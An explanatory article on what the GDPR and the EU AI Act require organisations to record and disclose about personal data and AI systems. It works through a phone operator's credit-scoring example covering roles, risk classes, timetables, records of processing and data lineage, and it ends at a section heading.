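# Transparency and traceability requirements for AI systems and personal data: what organisations must record and disclose

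## What organisations are asked to record and disclose, and why

Transparency and traceability requirements are legal duties on organisations that handle personal data or use artificial intelligence (AI). These organisations must keep records of the data they collect, the systems they build or buy, and the decisions they make with them, and must show parts of those records to outsiders. In the European Union, most of these duties come from two laws. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a payment history or a credit score filed under a customer number. The AI Act (2024) governs AI systems.

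Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards where data came from, how a system was built and what it did. Transparency means giving a regulator, the public or an affected person information about a system or about the use of personal data. A firm can have either without the other. A bank that keeps every input, model version and score for ten years, but answers every question with a standard letter, has traceability and almost no transparency. A retailer might describe its "fair and balanced" algorithm at length on its website when nobody at the company can establish which version of the model ran last March. No record supports what the retailer has disclosed, yet outsiders will probably think it more open than the bank.

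Official texts distinguish less sharply between transparency and traceability. According to PANELFIT, a European project on data protection guidance, the 2019 AI ethics guidelines from an expert group advising the European Commission divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act follows the guidelines and counts traceability as part of transparency. For the expert group, traceability meant documenting the data sets, how data was gathered and labelled, the algorithms and the decisions, so that someone could later find out why a decision was wrong. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) treats this as the minimum when a full explanation isn't possible, because a model's owner can still keep its inputs and outputs even if nobody can explain how it works.

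*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to be independently evaluated against a set standard. An auditor needs traceable records for this evaluation, but the records do not need to be public.

### Where the duties come from

The basic ideas date from the era of mainframe computers. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published its findings on computerised files about people. The HEW Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems' *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* drew on more than 100 witnesses and concluded that computers had tilted a balance: record systems could now affect people far more easily than people could affect them. The committee proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

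- No organisation may run a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- A person must be able to find out what a record contains about her and how the organisation uses it.
- She must be able to stop an organisation from reusing, without her consent, information it obtained for another purpose.
- She must be able to correct a record about her.
- The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must guard against misuse.

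Disclosure in this scheme was meant to let people correct the data an organisation held about them or stop its reuse.

The GDPR contains versions of all five principles and adds a burden of proof. Article 5(2) makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, responsible for following the data protection principles and for being "able to demonstrate compliance" with them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Accountability obligation* that organisations, not the authorities, must show that they comply. A company that handles personal data properly but keeps no records is therefore in breach. The lawyer Thomas Helbing says in *Accountability (Article 5(2) GDPR)* that the duty to demonstrate compliance is the only new element compared with the Data Protection Directive, the 1995 law that the GDPR replaced.

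The 1973 principles and Article 5(2) gave little guidance on how a statistical model turns data into a decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives this gap as a reason for the newer law, explaining that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. The AI Act therefore requires records of the AI system as well as of the data. Its most extensive duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. Credit scoring and recruitment are both included, though the duties for credit scoring start only in December 2027.

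### Who owes the duties, and to whom

Consider a mobile phone operator that receives 20,000 contract applications a month, or 240,000 a year. For each one it sends the applicant's details to a supplier, whose model returns a credit score. The operator's software accepts applicants above a threshold and refuses the rest. One woman receives a refusal. She has paid every bill she can remember and has no idea what counted against her. (The facts resemble those of Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case that went to the EU's Court of Justice.)

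Her refusal is probably an automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Two companies were involved, and they have different legal roles. The operator is the controller of the data on her application form. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, it is also the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The supplier is the provider, which developed the system or had it developed and supplies it under its own name.

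A company's roles depend on what it does, so it can hold several. If the supplier handles applicants' data only on the operator's behalf, it is a processor under the GDPR. If it also maintains its own credit files and decides how to use them, it is a controller for those files. If the operator had commissioned a model and put it into service under its own brand, it would be both provider and deployer.

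This division of labour makes it harder to explain a decision to the applicant, though she cannot see why. Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, entitles her to an explanation from the deployer, but the people who know how the model works are at the provider, so the deployer needs some information from the provider first. Recital 72 therefore calls for high-risk systems that deployers can understand, and the provider must supply instructions for use.

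Outside the two companies, there are three audiences. The affected person wants to know why this happened to her and what she can do about it. The regulator wants the file, including parts the applicant would not understand. Data protection authorities supervise the GDPR, and market surveillance authorities do most of the supervision of AI systems under the AI Act. The public, including journalists, researchers and future applicants, needs general information about the system but should not see the applicant's payment history. For general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, the Act requires the provider to write a public summary of the content on which it trained the model.

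A disclosure suited to one audience can be useless or harmful to another. The training text Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection's *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a competitor who could copy a company's pricing model and would gain the commercial strategy behind it at a fraction of the cost. Both EU laws deal with this by letting regulators see more than the public does and binding them to confidentiality.

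### From a record to something the applicant can use

The duties in the two laws make most sense as a chain with five links:

1. Somebody, or some system, makes a record.
2. The record is accurate.
3. Information from the record reaches a person who needs it.
4. That person understands it.
5. That person can act on it.

This chain is the reasoning that the separate articles share, although neither law sets it out in this form. If each of the five links held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases, and about 410 of 1,000 refused applicants would end up without usable information. Real links are not independent (an employer that neglects its logs may well neglect its notices too), but a high score on any one link is still weak evidence about the whole chain.

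An inspector can test whether a record exists by choosing an application at random and asking for its file. The file needs to cover more than the decision itself. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for keeping records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating it, because the fault may lie in an early choice such as the specification or the training data. In practice, records often fall short of this. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who work on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

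Accuracy is harder to establish, because a record alone doesn't show whether its contents are true. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, separates three properties that an auditor might confuse: conformance (the record has the right format), adequacy (its contents are specific enough to use) and fidelity (what it states about the decision is true). Software can check only the format. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented decision records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a standard format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose rule, scope and route of challenge were blank. Because the faults were planted, these results give no error rate for real records, but any false record in the right format would still pass. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues,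 which Brandes cites, some described colleagues who falsified entries or adjusted their timing, though most of those who noticed a change from accountability record-keeping called it positive. To detect such entries, an inspector needs evidence from outside the record, for instance a rerun of the archived model on the archived inputs to see whether it produces the same score.

The Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* sets the standard that information should be easily accessible, easy to understand and in clear and plain language. An organisation can count how many applicants received and opened a notice, but it has to ask them whether they understood it. People can easily receive information without understanding it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and Brandes drew 25 such statements, each from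 a different platform, from the public database. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule that the platform cited. This count is rough because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, but under a stricter reading it rises to 24.

The 1973 committee cared most about the link to action. The refused applicant could correct a wrong address, ask for a fresh decision or go to court. Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, notes in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. The test of this link is how many people then complained and how many decisions changed.

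### Privacy, accountability and trust

Lawmakers expect the chain to serve three aims, which do not all depend on the same links. Privacy, in the GDPR's sense, includes people's control over their own data. It depends heavily on the later links, because a person who cannot correct data or object to its use has no control, however well the controller keeps its files. The first link, record-keeping, can also harm privacy. Every log of a credit decision creates another record of the applicant's personal data, and the GDPR's principles require controllers to hold no more data than they need, for no longer than necessary.

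The political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted by Brandes, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A regulator can be that forum even if no applicant ever reads a notice. It cannot fill that role with false records, so accuracy matters more here than plain language.

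Trust is the least straightforward aim, because people can trust a system that does not deserve it. An honest disclosure about a bad scoring model ought to lower trust. Recital 7 of the GDPR refers to creating the trust that will let the digital economy develop, and the Commission presents the AI Act as a way to ensure that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer. Disclosure rules serve this aim well if they lead people to trust reliable systems more and unreliable ones less. A survey that finds only that notices make customers feel better does not measure this effect.

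### What the refused applicant's case should produce

By the time the operator has refused her and answered her questions, the following should exist.

| Record or disclosure | Who makes it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage: where each item about her came from, what happened to it and what someone made from it | Operator and supplier, each for its own data | Regulator; the applicant, in part, if she asks |
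| Account of which personal data the operator uses, why and for how long | Operator | Regulator |
| Technical documentation: the file on the model's design, data, testing and limits | Supplier | Regulator |
| Instructions for use | Supplier | Operator |
| Log: time-stamped entries that the system writes automatically as it runs | Supplier's system, with the operator keeping its share | Operator, supplier and regulator |
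| Decision record: score, threshold, any human review, outcome | Operator | Applicant and regulator |
| Notice of how the operator uses her data and that an AI system is involved | Operator | Applicant |
| Explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Operator | Applicant, on request |
| Entry in the EU database of high-risk systems | Supplier | Public |

The lineage, the log and the decision record together form an audit trail that lets an outsider reconstruct and check the sequence of events. *Explain Yourself*, by the consultancy Cutter, points out that organisations must give people notice about their data whether or not a machine makes the decision.

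The decision record is the item most likely to be missing, partly because neither law names it as a separate document. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging so that risks and substantial modifications can be identified, the system can be monitored after its release, and deployers can watch its operation. It doesn't list answering an applicant as a purpose, and it sets minimum log contents for certain biometric systems but not for credit scoring. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record the step between them, including which rule someone applied, on whose authority and within what limits. For the phone operator, that step is the threshold, which is in its own software rather than the supplier's model. If the operator has stored the applicant's score of, say, 412 and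 the word "refused", but has since changed the threshold without keeping the old one, it can tell her that her score was too low but not by how much.

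## Working out which duties apply and from when

Whether the phone operator must document its scoring decisions under the AI Act, and from what date, depends on its role, on what the scoring system is for and on when the supplier first sold it. An organisation can settle these points in four steps:

1. List the systems.
2. Identify the organisation's role for each one.
3. Classify each use.
4. Read off the duties and their dates.

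The list should include tools that a department bought on its own and AI features that arrived in an update to ordinary office software. For each entry, the organisation needs the version, the supplier, the intended purpose, the people affected and the personal data involved. It also needs the date on which the supplier first put that type and model on the EU market, because whether the high-risk duties apply at all can depend on that date. The supplier may be the only one who knows it.

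Under Article 3 of the AI Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A rule that an employee wrote, such as "refuse anyone with two unpaid bills", is therefore not an AI system. It still belongs on the list, because the GDPR covers automated decisions whatever technology makes them.

The next step is to identify the organisation's role for each system. An operator that buys its credit scores but builds its own chatbot is a deployer of the scoring system and the provider of the chatbot.

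### Classifying the use

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the AI Act. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses carry the most extensive duties, limited-risk uses mainly require disclosure, and minimal-risk uses carry almost no specific duties.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Lawyers often call these systems stand-alone. The second covers AI systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, where that product needs an outside assessment. Some medical devices fall into this group.

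Annex III covers the phone operator's system even though a phone contract isn't a loan. It includes any system intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect fraud. Recital 58 of the Act mentions telecommunications among the services that people can be denied because of a score.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow preparatory task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a credit scoring supplier can't use it. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in the EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

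For a typical operator, the exercise might produce this:

| System | Operator's role | Class | Main consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score from the supplier | Deployer | High-risk | Deployer duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Purchased tool that sorts CVs for shop jobs | Deployer | High-risk | Deployer duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Customer service chatbot built in-house | Provider and deployer | Limited risk | Customers must know that they are talking to an AI system, since 2 August 2026 |
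| Purchased tool that balances network traffic | Deployer | Probably minimal risk | No specific record or notice |

The network tool is probably minimal-risk, but it would be high-risk if it were a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, and its recitals exclude tools that serve only performance or efficiency. A tool still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so an operator should check more carefully any tool that could cut off emergency calls.

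The operator of the credit-scoring system must keep logs, provide notices and explanations, follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Before first use, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights under Article 27, which covers private companies when they use credit scoring. The supplier has more duties, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management and registration. It must also assess whether the system complies with the Act, but it can do this itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies.

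### How a deployer becomes a provider

The operator can take on the supplier's longer list without writing any code. Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. If the operator presents the supplier's score to its shops and customers as its own branded credit check, it becomes the provider, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the work differently.
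- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the supplier's model on the operator's own payment records would probably qualify.
- It turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. An employee who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to judge applicants' creditworthiness could do this to the company in an afternoon.

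Moving the acceptance threshold is harder to classify, because it can change thousands of outcomes a month without altering the model. If the supplier's assessment and instructions let customers choose a threshold within a stated range, a move within that range is a planned change. An operator that goes outside the range has a weaker case for calling the change planned. The contract should therefore state which settings the operator may change, and the operator should record and date each change.

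An operator that has become the provider needs the original provider's documentation to meet its new duties. Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendment made it possible to fine original providers that breach this duty, and component suppliers that fail to agree in writing on the help they will give.

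### The EU timetable

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and nothing in the AI Act suspends it. The AI Act's own duties start in stages:

- **2 February 2025:** the original eight prohibitions, and the duty to support staff in learning about AI, which the 2026 amendment has since softened.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
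- **2 August 2026:** the notices under Article 50, for instance that a person is talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **2 December 2026:** the marking of synthetic audio, images, video and text by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had no such grace period. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, started on the same day.
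- **2 December 2027:** duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk systems in regulated products.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council say they delayed these dates because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act, which is easier to follow than the amendment alone.

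The phone operator's duty to notify credit applicants comes from Article 26, which covers high-risk systems, so it starts in December 2027 rather than with the Article 50 notices. The GDPR already requires the operator to tell applicants how it uses their data. The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. An applicant refused credit before then would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

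### Systems already on the market

Many scoring systems will remain outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators (providers and others, including deployers) of a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as substantial modification. The article's wording is "significant changes in their designs", but Recital 177 treats the two as equivalent in substance.

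The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If the supplier lawfully sold the first copy of its scoring system in March 2025, an identical copy sold to a new customer in 2029 will also be exempt. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

Two operators might each refuse a woman in January 2028, one based on a score from a 2025 model and the other on a score from a model released that month. Both women have their GDPR rights, but only the woman scored by the newer model can count on the AI Act's documentation, logging and explanation duties. Neither can tell from her refusal letter whether those duties apply to her case.

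The rule also discourages suppliers from changing old models, because a supplier that redesigns its model to correct a bias may lose the exemption it would keep by leaving the bias in place. It is unclear how much routine retraining a supplier can do before the change becomes significant, so a supplier that wants to rely on the exemption should keep dated records of what it changed and why it judged the change minor.

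### The proposed GDPR amendments

The GDPR could also change. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also included the AI Act changes, but the two proposals then proceeded separately. The AI Act changes became law in July 2026. The GDPR changes have not, so organisations must still follow the existing text.

The proposal with the widest consequences for record-keeping was to change the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that could be used to identify someone would no longer necessarily have counted as personal. A credit supplier that holds payment histories under customer numbers might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover its files. Member states resisted from February 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a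 network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate. That text appeared to drop both the new definition and the changes to Article 22, the GDPR's provision on automated decisions.

Some governments thought the retreat from simplification went too far. In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that "there is not much simplification left". Later that month, the Council took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, as the Czech industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

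The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists other changes, including simpler handling of excessive requests from individuals, lighter information duties in some low-risk situations, and an exception, with safeguards, for sensitive data in AI development. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

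The Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations between the two institutions can't start without one. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft from two of its committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. By late August members had tabled more than 1,800 amendments, and Tar's *EU lawmakers' digital simplification amendments show divide over privacy* (2026) found them split over the definition of personal data. In October, Rudl reported that the Parliament expected to settle its position in February. That now looks optimistic, because on 7 December 2026 the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused over a split inside the European People's Party (EPP), its largest group.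 The confederation wants more simplification, so it has a stake in how people see the delay.

### Outside the European Union

A company that makes decisions about people in several countries has to repeat the procedure for each country. The four laws below all deal with automated or AI-assisted decisions, but they differ in what triggers a duty and how much the affected person learns.

| Law | What triggers it | Main disclosure | Applies from |
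|---|---|---|---|
| California: regulations on automated decision-making technology under the state's privacy act | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on credit, housing or jobs | Notice before use, a right to opt out with exceptions, and information about the logic on request | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using it |
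| Colorado: the 2026 law (SB 26-189) that replaced the state's AI Act of 2024 | Technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Notice of use, and an explanation after an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | "High-impact" uses, including loan screening, and generative AI | Advance notice to users and labels on generated content | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |
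| Australia: 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act | Computer programs that use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects | A description in the privacy policy of the kinds of decisions and personal information involved | 10 December 2026 |

Australia requires the least disclosure to individuals. A refused applicant there could read that the operator uses software to assess applications, but the new duty would not require the operator to tell her anything about her own case. California and Colorado are closer to the EU model because a person can learn something about the decision that affected her.

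These laws change quickly, so a company should check the official text before relying on any row. Colorado's legislature, for example, postponed the 2024 Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. A compliance team that had based its records on the original Act would have prepared for duties that never applied.

### The dispute over cost and delay

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's simplification too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far.

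In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment is "more cosmetic than real" because it mostly delays the requirements. This is close to the truth for a large credit scoring supplier, which has 16 more months but must still produce almost everything it would have had to produce in 2026.

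Smaller firms gain more from the amendment, which extends a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. It also creates a category of "small mid-cap" enterprises, which get simpler documentation templates and lower caps on fines. Orrick describes these as firms with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets.

Opponents of the wider package worry about the people affected by these decisions. Rudl notes that trade unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups called the Commission's plans the greatest setback for digital fundamental rights. During the 16-month delay, the phone operator would score about 320,000 applications without the AI Act's high-risk safeguards. The GDPR, including its rules on automated decisions, would still protect these applicants, but the supplier would not have to test, document and register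 its system before anyone is refused.

Supporters of the delay reasonably argue that companies could not sensibly comply while the standards were missing. When talks on the amendment stalled in April 2026, EPP negotiator Arba Kokalari insisted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the Act "needs simplification" and that negotiators had to finish in time for the high-risk rules. Missing standards justify a later start, but they are a much weaker reason to exempt systems sold before then indefinitely. That exemption could leave more people without the safeguards than the 16-month delay will.

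The argument about cost should rest on figures for a single system rather than the total savings that politicians quote. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the headline claim of €5 billion saved by 2029, but this covers the whole package, including changes to cookie rules. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, which is two or three cents for each of the phone operator's 240,000 annual applications.

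These forecasts predate the final text and leave out a large fixed cost. A study done for the Commission on the same proposal estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A supplier with fifty products can spread this cost across them, whereas a start-up with one scoring model might pay more for the management system than the model is worth.

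## Tracing personal data from collection to model

The phone operator must already keep a record of how it uses personal data, and the delays to the AI Act do not affect this duty. Article 30 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires each controller to maintain a written record of its processing activities, with an entry for each one, such as deciding on contract applications, sending bills or paying staff. Thomas Helbing's *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)* describes this record as the GDPR's central documentation instrument. The operator does not file it anywhere but must give it to the data protection authority on request.

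The operator's entry for its credit decisions might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Does Article 30 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and contacts | Operator's name and address; data protection officer's email address | Yes |
| Purpose | Deciding whether to accept applications for phone contracts | Yes |
| People | Applicants, about 240,000 a year | Yes, but not the number |
| Personal data | Name, address, date of birth, bank details, credit score, decision | Yes, by category |
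| Recipients | Credit scoring supplier; hosting company | Yes, by category |
| Transfers outside the European Economic Area | None | Yes |
| Time limits for erasure | Refused applications: 12 months. Accepted: three years after the contract ends | Where possible |
| Security | Encryption, access by job role, quarterly review of access rights | Where possible, in general terms |
| Source of each item | Application form; supplier for the score | No |
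| System and settings | Scoring system 4.2; acceptance threshold 430 since 1 May | No |
| Impact assessment | Reference number and date of last review | No |

The last three rows are worth adding because the required fields cover where data go but leave out models and where the data came from. An operator could complete every required field and still be unable to find the table that holds an applicant's address.

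The supplier keeps its own record. It needs a full entry for its own credit files and a shorter one for work it does only on the operator's behalf. The shorter entry lists its customers, the kinds of processing it does for them, any transfers and its security measures. An inspector can compare the two companies' records. If the operator lists the supplier as a recipient of bank details but the supplier's entry doesn't mention them, one of the records is wrong.

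### The exemption for smaller organisations

Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of processing, but its exceptions mean that it rarely helps. The exemption doesn't apply if the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data or criminal records. The Article 29 Working Party's *WP 29 Position Paper Article 30(5) GDPR* sets out how the EU's data protection authorities interpret these exceptions. Any one of them is enough to trigger the duty to keep records, as Ropes & Gray's *GDPR requirement to maintain a record of processing activities* (2018) explains. A shop with five employees pays them every month, which is more than occasional, so it needs an entry for payroll.

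A wider exemption is close to becoming law. It belongs to a separate package from the GDPR amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), which negotiators agreed in June, organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff would need entries only for two kinds of activity:

- those likely to result in a high risk to people, and
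- core activities that require a data protection officer, such as large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data.

Parliament approved the change in November, as Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported. According to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), the package still needed the Council's formal adoption in late November.

The limit depends only on headcount, so a company with 300 staff and billions in revenue could use the exemption. Public authorities could not use it, according to the recitals.

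If the phone operator had 900 staff, it could drop the entry for its visitor list and probably the one for payroll. It would have to keep the entry for credit decisions, because they are high-risk.

The change will probably save less work than the threshold suggests. To show that an activity needs no entry, a company must first judge its risk, which it can hardly do without a list of its activities. It must also still answer people who ask what it holds about them. In *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the EU's own data protection supervisor accepted that the existing exemption "did not always achieve its goal", but described the record as a useful tool for transparency and for giving effect to people's rights. They also asked why the Commission had proposed a limit of 750 staff after first considering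 500. The agreed text raised the limit to 1,000.

### The link to the impact assessment

Article 35 sets the test for high risk and requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing starts. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. If a high risk remains despite the measures, it must consult the authority before going ahead.

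Article 35(3) lists three cases that always need an assessment. One is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where the results lead to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The operator's credit decisions fit this description closely.

The assessment starts from the facts in the record, and changes to the record show when someone should review the assessment. If the supplier starts using rental payments in its score, the operator should add that category of data to its entry and reconsider the risks, since people who have never rented may now score differently. A 2024 assessment of a model with 25 inputs is weak evidence about a 2026 model with 40 inputs.

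### Training data under the AI Act

Article 30 entries describe activities in general terms. Article 10 of the AI Act goes down to the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It requires the provider to manage, among other things:

- how it collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
- how it prepared them, including labelling, cleaning, updating and combining;
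- what it assumes the data measure;
- whether there are enough suitable data, and where the gaps are;
- possible biases, and what it did about them.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

Under origin, the credit supplier might record that eleven phone and energy companies provided payment histories from 2021 to 2025, which they had collected for billing. The original purpose matters because the GDPR restricts reuse for incompatible purposes. Under assumptions, the supplier might record that a "default" means a bill more than 90 days overdue. That definition includes customers who withheld payment during a dispute, which anyone investigating the refused applicant's score would need to know.

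Article 10 doesn't mention lineage or say how detailed the record must be. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. To check where data came from, an assessor would confirm that the organisation logs each transformation, tracks versions of its data sets and documents their source and limitations. The paper classes every check as either a "control", which examines procedures and documents, or a "test", which measures how something behaves. All the checks on lineage and data set versions are controls.

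A false lineage record could therefore pass, so an assessor should also trace 20 random training rows back to the companies that supplied them and compare the values.

### Recording the links

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such records in 2013. PROV, short for provenance, describes any history with three kinds of thing:

- An *entity* is something with a history, such as the payments table as it stood on 1 March.
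- An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as the cleaning job that ran that night.
- An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software with responsibility for an activity, such as the data engineering team.

Links connect the data, jobs and teams. The cleaning job *used* the payments table, the cleaned table *was generated by* the job, and the job *was associated with* the team. Someone can follow these links backwards from a model to its sources, or forwards from a source to everything made from it.

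The links are only useful if each entity is a fixed version. "The payments table" changes every day, so a link to it doesn't show which data a model was trained on. The supplier therefore needs to give each snapshot and model version its own permanent identifier, and to record which version of the code each job ran.

PROV also has a separate link for *was derived from*, because a job can use one dataset and produce another without deriving the second from the first. Suppose a job reads payments and addresses and writes two tables, one of which contains only corrected addresses. A tool that assumes every output depends on every input will wrongly link the payments to the address table. In a large company, thousands of such false links can make almost every dataset appear to come from almost every other.

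The supplier can have staff enter the links by hand in a spreadsheet or data catalogue. This costs little at first and can capture things that software doesn't detect, such as a file that arrived by email. The record goes out of date as soon as someone changes a data-processing job and forgets to update the entry.

An organisation can also extract the links between datasets from its code. A program reads the database queries, without running them, and works out which tables and columns feed which others. This covers old data-processing jobs quickly, but it shows what the code could do rather than what it did, and it is less reliable for queries that a program builds as it runs.

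Collecting links at run time gives the best evidence of what happened. Each job logs its inputs and outputs as it runs, for example in the format of OpenLineage, an open standard for this purpose. This method misses jobs that nobody has connected to the system and tables that an analyst downloads to a laptop. A supplier with a few dozen jobs would do well to collect links at run time and use manual entries for data that arrive from outside.

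### Datasets, columns or single records

The supplier must also choose how finely to track. Suppose its source table holds 24 monthly payments for each of 2 million people, or 48 million rows. From this table it makes three others:

- a cleaned payments table;
- a table with one summary row per person, made from the cleaned payments;
- a table of default rates by region, also made from the cleaned payments, which it uses for management reports.

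The organisation takes two training snapshots from the summary table, one in January and one in July. Each is a random sample of 60% of the people in the table (1.2 million rows), with customer numbers left out. The organisation trains models 1 and 2 on the January snapshot and models 3 and 4 on the July one.

| Level | What it can establish | Links in this example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
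| Data set | Which tables and models depend on a source | 9 | Connecting each job once |
| Column | Which model inputs depend on a particular field | A few hundred, with about 40 inputs | Reading every query and script correctly |
| Record | Which rows about one person went where | About 146 million | Changing jobs to carry identifiers, and protecting the result |

The record-level figure comes from 48 million links into each of the three derived tables and 1.2 million into each snapshot. At 16 bytes a link, they would take up only about 2.3 gigabytes. Most of the work is in rewriting jobs to preserve identifiers through every step, including steps that merge many rows into one, rather than in storing the links. Each monthly rebuild of the tables adds new links.

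Record-level lineage also creates a privacy risk, because it records in detail where each person's data are. Someone who stole it together with a training snapshot could restore the names that the supplier had removed from the rows.

Column-level lineage is useful when the supplier loses the right to use one field. If an energy company withdraws permission for its "late payment" flag, data-set-level lineage would leave every table and model potentially affected. Column-level lineage could show that only three of the 40 inputs depend on the flag. It can also show that an input called "area score" comes from postcodes, which may act as a proxy for ethnicity.

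### One erasure request, followed through

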